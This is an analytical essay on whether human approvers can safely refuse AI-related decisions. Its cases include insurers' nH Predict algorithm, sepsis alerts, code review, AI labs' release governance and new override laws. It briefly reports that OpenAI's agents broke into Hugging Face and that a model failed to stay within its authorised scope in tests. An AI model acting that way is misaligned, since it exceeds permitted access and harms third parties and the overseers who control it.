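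In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on Medicare Advantage insurers. According to Elkins's summary, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group pointed out that the investigation also covered other tools, including one that authorised care automatically, so the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone. The finding is about denials rather than insurers' employees, and the increase could reflect pressure on coordinators, stricter doctors or both.

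| Question | Documents and former staff | Lawsuit | Court or Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did case managers have a 1% target? | Yes, in two internal documents | Alleged, citing the press | No finding |
| Did the company punish those who missed it? | Several described the threat, and one said it contributed to her dismissal | Alleged as a general practice | No finding |
| Did nH Predict decide coverage? | Staff said doctors deferred to it; the company denies this | Alleged | The court has left this open |
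| Did denials increase? | Care providers said so | Alleged | The Senate report found that the rate more than doubled |

The filings of August 2026 were about money. The plaintiffs say one measure of their loss is how much they overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review by clinicians. On 10 August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which prevents a court from awarding damages that would in effect replace a price approved by a regulator. Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026) objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* that the company could have raised this defence years earlier.

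Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs an extra month, until 14 October, to disclose their experts. It also required both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines, including the previous 31 December deadline for class certification, which determines whether patients can sue as a group. If the defence succeeds, it could defeat the claim for overpaid premiums without the court deciding whether coordinators were free to disagree with the algorithm.

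### How a target would affect a nurse

A hospital could create the same problem with a target for responding to alerts. Suppose nurses on a ward receive 200 sepsis alerts a month, 50 of them false, and managers want staff to start treatment after 90% of alerts. The nurses can decline treatment only 20 times a month and still meet the target. At least 30 false alerts would then lead to treatment, even if the nurses recognise every false alert and hospital policy tells them to use their own judgment.

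The hospital would have good reason to count responses, because untreated sepsis can kill and it needs to know if staff are ignoring alerts. But it would learn more by checking a sample of the declined alerts than by limiting the number that nurses may decline. A nurse such as Hart, whose patient had a dialysis catheter, could then explain why fluids were dangerous without the refusal counting toward the ward's limit.

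Some nurses also need someone else's approval to override an alert. Beebe, the nurse whose patient had leukaemia, had to ask a physician. This rule can prevent dangerous mistakes, but it means the nurse can refuse only if a physician has time and is willing to agree. If the physician is judged by the same target, asking for permission gives the nurse little protection.

### How a target would affect a code reviewer

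In software, an output target can weaken review even if it applies only to the people writing the code. Suppose an engineer reviews 12 changes a day and spends 20 minutes on each, or four hours in total. If her company tells its developers to double their output with AI, she will have 24 changes to review, which would take eight hours. To keep the same amount of time for her other work, she would have to cut each review to ten minutes.

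Refusing a change also takes the reviewer more time than approving it, because the author will correct it and send it back. If she rejects a quarter of the 24 changes once, she has 30 reviews to do, which would take ten hours at 20 minutes each. She could go home earlier if she approved more of them the first time, so she has a reason to do that even if her manager has said nothing about refusals.

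This would be hard to see in the company's records, because a higher approval rate can also mean that the code is better. Reverts, in which engineers undo a change after approving it, give some indication of quality. But if the company goes from merging 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 and the revert rate stays at 2%, the number of bad changes it finds doubles from 20 to 40. Revert counts also exclude faults that nobody has found yet, and those that a team in a hurry may fix with another change instead of undoing the first.

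A revert, like a planted error that gets through, doesn't show whether the reviewer missed the fault or noticed it and kept quiet. A company could find out by privately asking reviewers which changes they had doubts about when they approved them. If reviewers had noticed the faults that later led to reverts, giving them more time to read would not have been enough.

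## Can staff at AI companies hold up a release?

A safety lead who reads a new model's test results faces the code reviewer's problem on a larger scale, because refusing can delay work that hundreds of colleagues want to finish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies on who must agree before a potentially dangerous model goes ahead. These policies mostly leave the decision to a few executives or internal councils. Other staff can advise the decision-makers or report a breach of the policy.

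### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that could cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks. If a model reaches the capability level OpenAI calls High, the company promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. At the next level, Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews those safeguards. It can recommend that OpenAI release the model, test it further or strengthen its safeguards, but leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A release can therefore go ahead even if a member advises against it. Under the original 2023 framework, the chief executive appointed members for one-year terms, *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reported. Members who wanted another term therefore depended on an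 executive with strong reasons to want releases.

When OpenAI introduced the framework, it said the board could reverse leadership's release decisions, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. A board committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter now oversees safety. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, leadership briefs this committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee can delay a release. But if a briefing leaves out a tester's doubts, the committee may never learn of them.

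Using the board's power can also be difficult. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He returned within days. The dispute was not about a particular release, but a director considering blocking one now knows that staff may side with management.

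### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) designates one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". The officer and the chief executive also approve the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and they decide whether the company's assessment of the danger is adequate.

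The officer's role is the closest to the approver's of any in these companies' policies. But a refusal right depends heavily on who appoints the officer, what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and whether the chief executive may replace an officer who refuses. Anthropic's policy specifies none of these.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can choose some of the directors, normally receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, expressed doubt that the trust would be a meaningful check. The post predates April 2026, when Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review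 of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

Other employees can criticise a draft report, and the company passes their criticism to the two executives and later to the board and the trust. A researcher can therefore get an objection to the directors without bypassing anyone, which Thiokol's engineers never managed before the Challenger launch. But the directors usually see the objection only after the decision has been made. They could still reverse the decision, but they would have to overrule the chief executive.

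The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level. Google has since revised the framework. Sharing responsibility across a council can protect a member who objects, but it can also let every member assume that somebody else has checked the evidence.

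### What the companies promise people who object

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its scaling policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. The 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for anonymous reports to the officer, who might have approved the decision being reported. The company now also promises to investigate reports promptly, update the board on them every quarter and protect the people who make them from retaliation. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a separate anti-retaliation policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

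These promises concern noncompliance. Suppose a researcher agrees that Anthropic followed every required step but thinks its argument for a model's safety is weak. She has no breach to report, so the promise against retaliation, as worded in the scaling policy, does not clearly cover her. She can raise her objection in the internal feedback, but her protection then depends on her managers' general attitude. If a safety policy makes fewer firm commitments, fewer objections count as reports of a breach.

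OpenAI's framework directs employees who suspect a violation to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, which prohibits retaliation. Google's code of conduct also prohibits retaliation against workers who report possible violations of it. California and EU law add some protection for people who report AI dangers. These policies and laws help people who raise concerns, but they don't give a safety researcher the power to withhold approval.

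### What staff said about earlier launches

The best-known account of a hurried launch is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The company had compressed the tests into about a week. The Post's three sources withheld their names for fear of retaliation. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

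In April 2025 the Financial Times, again citing unnamed people, reported that testers now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, publicly made a similar complaint. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and expected them to perform better if more effort went into drawing out their abilities. Its tests may therefore have understated what the models could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. It told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch.

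A shorter test can be nearly as thorough as a longer one if automation lets testers do more each day. Suppose each day of testing has a 5% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. Testers would find it 23% of the time in five days and 95% of the time in sixty. If automation let them do ten times as much each day, five days would equal fifty, and they would find the flaw 92% of the time. OpenAI's reply is therefore reasonable if automated tests can find the same flaws as people. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what the tests covered, because running the same easy test ten times as often adds little.

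None of these accounts identifies anyone who refused to approve a launch. They are better evidence that deadlines limited what testers could learn. A safety lead with one week to test may approve a launch in good faith because she hasn't found the problem that would have made her refuse.

### The price of speaking after leaving

An approver who loses an argument can threaten to resign and tell the public why. Until May 2024, that threat was expensive to carry out at OpenAI, because the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it, or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

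After Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about them and was embarrassed, according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Clearly Freaked Out by Reaction to News*. He and other executives answered questions about the terms at a staff meeting, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms or cancel anyone's vested equity, according to a memo described in NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, unless their agreements also bound OpenAI not to disparage them.

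Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, though a threat to do so can silence people even if it is never carried out. At least one former employee said they had lost equity worth several times their family's net worth by refusing to sign, according to Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, also said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. OpenAI's memo said it had not cancelled any vested equity, so these people may have given it up because they believed it was already lost.

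In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

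Companies have since adopted some of the letter's requests. Anthropic now promises that non-disparagement clauses will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that such a clause exists. Its anonymous reports go to people inside the company, or to a board member if they concern the Responsible Scaling Officer. The letter had also asked for a way to report to regulators and outside experts. Even if companies granted every request, employees would have the right to warn about a release but not to stop it.

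### A cost warning for the whole company

Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in 2023, committed the company to halt development or deployment if its tests showed that a model was too dangerous for the available safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The company cited the pace of AI progress, the lack of federal regulation and a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety.

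Anthropic's current policy also says that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This may be true, but it is also a warning about the consequences of waiting, like the one the database engineer received from her manager, except that the consequences now include harm that someone else might do.

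Suppose Anthropic would normally hold back a model if the chance of a disaster exceeded 1%, but there is an 80% chance that a competitor's model will soon cause the same disaster anyway. Holding back would then prevent the disaster only one time in five, so the risk would have to exceed 5% to justify the same delay. A safety lead who has studied her own company's model for months has no special knowledge of competitors' models, so she can't easily dispute the 80% estimate. Staff at those competitors may be hearing the same argument about Anthropic.

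The company has kept some limits on the argument. It promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all the relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risks and it can't yet match them. However, it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. The board and the trust must also approve Risk Reports in exactly those cases where executives rely on the comparison with competitors, so more people can refuse when that argument weakens a safety objection.

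Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, so an employee can still ask for a pause. Unlike the gas workers, who had written procedures, she can no longer cite a general rule that requires one, and has to persuade colleagues that stopping is wise.

OpenAI made an exception based on competitors' actions before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

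Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, though he credited it for admitting the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new policy at Anthropic, says the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. The new policy also includes a public roadmap of safety goals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic accepts that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, so a miss could hurt its reputation but wouldn't stop a release.

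Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, some of which strengthened outside oversight. The July version restricted unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them, but the rest now get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company, but the change means fewer people can check the complete argument for a release.

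In October 2026 Anthropic said it was planning a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish, cites a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy shortly before its stock market listing.

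### OpenAI says no to itself

OpenAI held up its own work several times in the summer of 2026. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a different, still unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused all activities with Astra that failed to meet stricter security requirements.

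OpenAI also paused for two weeks the training that prepares models for deployment and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

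Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This kind of halt is easier on safety staff than case-by-case refusal because work stops by default, and the people who want to resume it have to show that they meet the conditions. No individual has to tell a colleague to stop, but somebody still has to refuse when a team wrongly claims to have met the conditions.

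On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level and required stronger safeguards. It began releasing the model two days later. The earlier pause still served its purpose if the new safeguards were good enough.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

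These decisions show that an AI company can hold back a release even when it has a great deal to lose by waiting. They reveal much less about its employees. A tester may have reported the failures in GPT-6.1 Astra and met no disagreement. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended a delay that leaders at first resisted. Or leaders may have feared another public break-in and decided to wait before any safety staff objected. In each case, the public would see a shelved release and wouldn't know whether anyone later suffered for asking for the delay.

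A release that goes ahead is equally hard to interpret, because the safety staff may all have supported it or leadership may have rejected their advice. OpenAI could reveal more by publishing how often the Safety Advisory Group advised against a release and how often leaders went ahead anyway.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI or OpenAI's approach to it. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

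Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported both accounts. The researchers said in an open letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

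OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not specify the additional breach in the statement, which was published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

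Neither side's account has been independently confirmed. The researchers' criticism makes retaliation plausible, and the lack of written reasons makes the company's account harder to check. But mishandling confidential information is an ordinary reason to dismiss someone, and public concern alone does not set the three apart, since Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition for slower AI development, a group she guessed was 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading AI companies. OpenAI could also have treated a real breach more harshly because of who committed it.

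The dismissals may discourage objections even if OpenAI's account is true, because colleagues can't see the evidence either. Suppose a safety lead comes to believe that refusing a release raises her chance of dismissal by one percentage point, and that dismissal would cost her unvested shares worth ten years' pay. Her expected loss from refusing rises by 1.2 months' pay. If her other costs match the database engineer's, refusing now costs her 1.7 months' pay in total, compared with two months' pay for approving something harmful. She would therefore refuse only if she thought the release was more than 85% likely to be harmful, up from 25%.

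The calculation leaves out her conscience, which matters a great deal to someone who chose to work on safety, and the effect of a disaster on her shares. But shares also give her and her colleagues a reason to want a successful release.

The three researchers did not lose their jobs for refusing a release, on either side's account. Their case is closer to speaking up or whistleblowing. The same is true of other prominent departures reported by Transformer and by Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*:

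| Who | Company and year | How they left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Resigned | Safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Resigned | He doubted that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI became more powerful |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI, 2024 | Reportedly dismissed | Alleged leaks |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Resigned | He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives |
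| David Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | Resigned | He found its risk culture inadequate |
| Wang, Balesni and Korbak | OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissed | Disputed |

Resigning can draw attention to a danger, but it doesn't hold up a release unless the company needs that person's approval and can't find a replacement. It also removes a potential objector from future decisions. If four members of a ten-person safety team would oppose a risky release and three of them resign, the company may later find much more agreement among the remaining seven without having persuaded anyone.

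### What outside assessors may learn from staff

Outsiders may soon see somewhat more of how OpenAI makes these decisions. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of outside evaluators with employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that the arrangement falls short of that pledge because the projects are brief, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to.

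Apollo has disclosed that it can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false claims. But if an employee said that a manager had privately pressed her to approve a release, Apollo might have no other evidence, and OpenAI would decide whether to confirm an accusation against itself.

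Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. The reviewers could therefore find out whether the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a decision. They are not asked to judge whether the decision was right, and an approval given under pressure would look the same to them as any other.

OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, so Transluce might learn whether a bad result has ever delayed a model. Transluce would also need to follow the ratings, pay and assignments of the person who reported the result to learn how they fared afterwards.

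## What do laws on overriding AI protect?

A company can change or break a promise to protect people who object, so approvers would be safer if the law protected them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules on overriding AI. Most of the rules in force require that someone be able to override a system, but don't address what an employer may do to that person afterwards.

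### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much;
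- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop doing so and inform the provider and the regulator. An overseer with a serious objection can therefore point to a legal duty, much as the gas workers found it helpful to cite a written procedure.

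Neither article mentions reprisals. Suppose a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants trains a reviewer, gives her written authority to reject the scores, and provides an expert she can consult. It then gives her a poor performance rating because she rejects too many scores. The bank has broken no express term of either article. A regulator could argue that a reviewer who is penalized for using her authority doesn't have it in practice, but this argument is untested. If it succeeded, the bank could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the fine wouldn't undo the reviewer's rating.

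Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. When the database engineer's manager told her that two colleagues had already agreed, she had no assurance that they had each checked the action separately.

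The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even after the new dates, an AI agent's change to an ordinary customer database would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so the engineer who reviews it would gain nothing from Articles 14 and 26.

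### The federal Right to Override Act

The Right to Override Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025 as S. 2997, would forbid employers to take an "adverse employment action" against health professionals for overriding an AI system's output. The bill's definition of this action is broad enough to include a bad performance review, a worse schedule, a missed promotion and the loss of a training opportunity.

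An override only has to be appropriate in the professional's judgment at the time, within the limits of her profession, so she would keep her protection even if she turned out to be wrong. The bill also covers professionals who decide for an insurer whether to pay for care. NaviHealth's case managers, many of them nurses or therapists, would probably qualify when they approved a longer stay than the algorithm predicted.

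Employers would have to set up a committee on these AI systems, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers and with union members where there is a union. It would meet at least quarterly and report on how the employer's policies were working. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but could reject them.

The bill's most unusual clause would require an employer's policy to prohibit sharing records that show how often a particular professional, or a small group whose members are easy to identify, follows or overrides the AI. For its 1% target, NaviHealth compared each case manager's results with the algorithm's predictions, so those monthly figures would probably count as such records. But the bill does not define "sharing". If a supervisor may still look up the figures in the company's own system, the clause would achieve little.

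If the clause does keep supervisors from seeing the figures, it removes an easy way to punish people for overriding, but it also makes a nurse whose overrides are usually mistaken harder to find. To limit this problem, the bill lets employers review how the AI performs and allows individual data in legal proceedings over negligence or other violations. A nurse who sued over retaliation could therefore ask for her colleagues' figures.

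The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on policies, training and data. The Labor Department would handle retaliation and could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeated violations. An employee could also go straight to federal court, where a judge could order temporary reinstatement while the case continued. Employers could not use an arbitration agreement signed in advance to keep the employee out of court.

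A court could award an employee between $5,000 and $20,000 for each act of retaliation over an override, on top of actual losses. This matters most when the retaliation is mild. Without that added award, a nurse who lost a $1,000 raise would have little reason to sue, and few lawyers would take the case.

The bill would not protect her from a malpractice claim if her override harmed a patient. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

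### What California's legislature passed

California came closer to enacting a similar protection. AB 2575, by Assembly member Liz Ortega, cleared both houses on 31 August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), was narrower than the version a state licensing board had reviewed in April, and no longer required hospitals to give staff detailed information about each AI tool.

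| Clause | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Health professionals, including those who decide coverage | Workers providing direct patient care |
| Protected decision | Overriding the AI | Overriding the AI or relying on it |
| Role of that decision in the punishment | A contributing reason | The sole reason |
| Records of individual overrides | Employer must ban sharing | No rule |
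| Committee with ordinary staff | Required | Not required |
| Where to complain | Labor Department or federal court | State Labor Commissioner |
| AI maker blames a clinician for not overriding | No rule | Cannot escape liability entirely this way |

AB 2575's protection for workers who relied on the AI seems fair, since hospitals choose the tools and expect staff to use them. But it could have weakened the bill's effect on refusals. If a law halved only what the database engineer stood to lose by refusing, her threshold for refusing would fall from 25% to 12.5%. If it also halved what she stood to lose by approving something harmful, the threshold would stay at 25%. A nurse would still have some reasons for caution that a law on employers' reprisals wouldn't affect, because she could harm her patient or lose her licence.

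The last main clause of AB 2575 covered who pays when an AI harms a patient. A company that sells a faulty alert may argue that the nurse should have overridden it, and that her failure to do so was a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves the company of liability. The bill would have ruled out that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. The company could still have argued that the nurse was partly to blame, say 30%, but not that her mistake removed its own liability entirely.

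### The arguments for and against

Ortega argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems that may be opaque or wrong, and that the workers then risk blame when a recommendation fails. Her statement appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation, which sponsored the bill, said that AI tools already affect treatment, discharge and nurses' workloads while the law does little to protect clinicians' judgment.

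The California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis for the floor vote, also describes a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients from chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI and 76% to 78% with a well-designed model. With a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell to 62%. This is good evidence that clinicians don't reliably catch a bad system's errors, which supports the clause on liability. It is weaker evidence for the ban on retaliation, because clinicians who believe the AI raise no objection that an employer could punish.

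Hospitals, insurers and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition letter to state senators, warned that workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override AI without review. The coalition feared that hospitals would be unable to deal with dangerous mistakes, because a hospital that disciplined a nurse for ignoring a correct alert could face a retaliation complaint.

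The coalition sent its letter on 18 August, and the Senate amended the bill three times over the following ten days. The final text preserved workers' duties to meet the standard of care and follow written policies. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for poor care, provided her override of the AI was not the only reason. But those duties would not have included following a policy that told her to accept the AI's output.

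This exception would have led to disputes. Suppose a hospital requires nurses to start fluids within an hour of a sepsis alert. The policy doesn't mention deferring to AI, but a nurse can't follow it and also reject the alert. Hospitals and nurses could also disagree about whether a rule like the one that required Beebe to ask a physician before overriding an alert is supervision or a ban on overriding.

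The technology industry group TechNet and two allied organisations objected instead that the definition of an AI tool was broad enough to include note-taking and scheduling software, and that the disclosure rules would create work without helping patients. The final version met much of this criticism by excluding appointment scheduling and dropping the disclosure rules.

The cost estimates for the April version suggest that the ban on retaliation was fairly cheap. The state expected the Labor Commissioner to need more than $300,000 a year to enforce it. The University of California expected to spend about $30 million a year on the whole bill, mainly to audit its tools and get information from vendors.

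### Why the governor vetoed it

Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Newsom objected that the test of whether an employer had acted "solely" because of an override was impractical, and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. It also reports that he praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that his message did not discuss the liability clause, so his view of it is unknown.

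The bill was meant to keep the Commissioner out of medical disputes. The Commissioner would have decided why the employer acted, without having to decide whether the nurse had met the standard of care. These questions can often be answered separately. If a hospital said it had suspended a nurse for withholding fluids, the Commissioner could check whether it had suspended other nurses who withheld fluids when no AI was involved. An email from a manager complaining about the nurse's override rate would also help, and the Commissioner wouldn't need medical training to understand it.

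But sometimes the best evidence that an employer is lying is that its medical explanation makes no sense. If a hospital claimed that any competent nurse would have given fluids to a patient like Hart's, who was on dialysis, the Commissioner would need to know something about dialysis to see why the claim is weak. Newsom's objection therefore has some force. A new bill could address it by letting the Commissioner ask the nursing board for an opinion.

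His two objections are hard to satisfy together. Under a strict "solely" test, the Commissioner could dismiss a complaint as soon as the hospital showed one genuine clinical reason for its action. A more generous test would require the Commissioner to decide how much that reason had mattered, which would take more medical judgment.

### What "solely" would mean for a nurse with a poor rating

Suppose a nurse overrides a sepsis alert in March, and in June her manager gives her a poor rating, citing slowness. The hospital scores nurses out of 100 and treats anything below 60 as poor. The manager would otherwise have given her 70 but gave her 50. He may have marked her down for slowness, the override or both.

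Her chances depend on the legal test. The table compares the "solely" test with two others. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, she loses if she would have received the same rating anyway. For complaints to the Labor Department, the Senate bill borrows a test from an aviation whistleblower law, under which the hospital must clearly prove that it would have given her the same rating anyway.

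| Points lost for slowness | Points lost for the override | "Solely" | Same rating anyway? | Contributing reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | She wins | She wins | She wins |
| 5 | 15 | She loses | She wins | She wins |
| 15 | 5 | She loses | She loses | She wins unless the hospital has clear proof |

In the second row, the override lowered her score from an acceptable 65 to a poor 50, but she loses under "solely" because slowness also took off five points. In the third row, she would have scored 55 without the override, so the hospital deserves to win if it can prove that. In every row, the rating form would show 50 points and a comment about slowness.

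In a real case, nobody would see the manager's arithmetic. The hospital would look for evidence that the nurse was slow, and it could probably find a late chart or a long shift for almost any nurse. The Commissioner could reject this explanation if the hospital had invented it, but if it was partly true, the nurse would lose under a strict reading of "solely".

Overriding the AI can also slow a nurse's work. If she spends 25 minutes on each override examining the patient, calling a doctor and recording her reasons, ten overrides a month take more than four hours. A hospital that times her work can then rate her poorly for being slow, without mentioning the AI.

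The word "solely" was a later addition to the bill. The privacy committee's summary of the 9 April version describes a ban on retaliation "based on" an override, and "solely" appears in the 23 April version. The addition made the bill easier on employers, but it also gave the governor one of his reasons to reject it.

### Does AB 1979 protect the clinician?

Newsom signed AB 1979 on the day of the veto. From 1 January 2027, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to use independent professional judgment when an AI system informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI independently perform tasks that the law reserves for licensed staff (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026).

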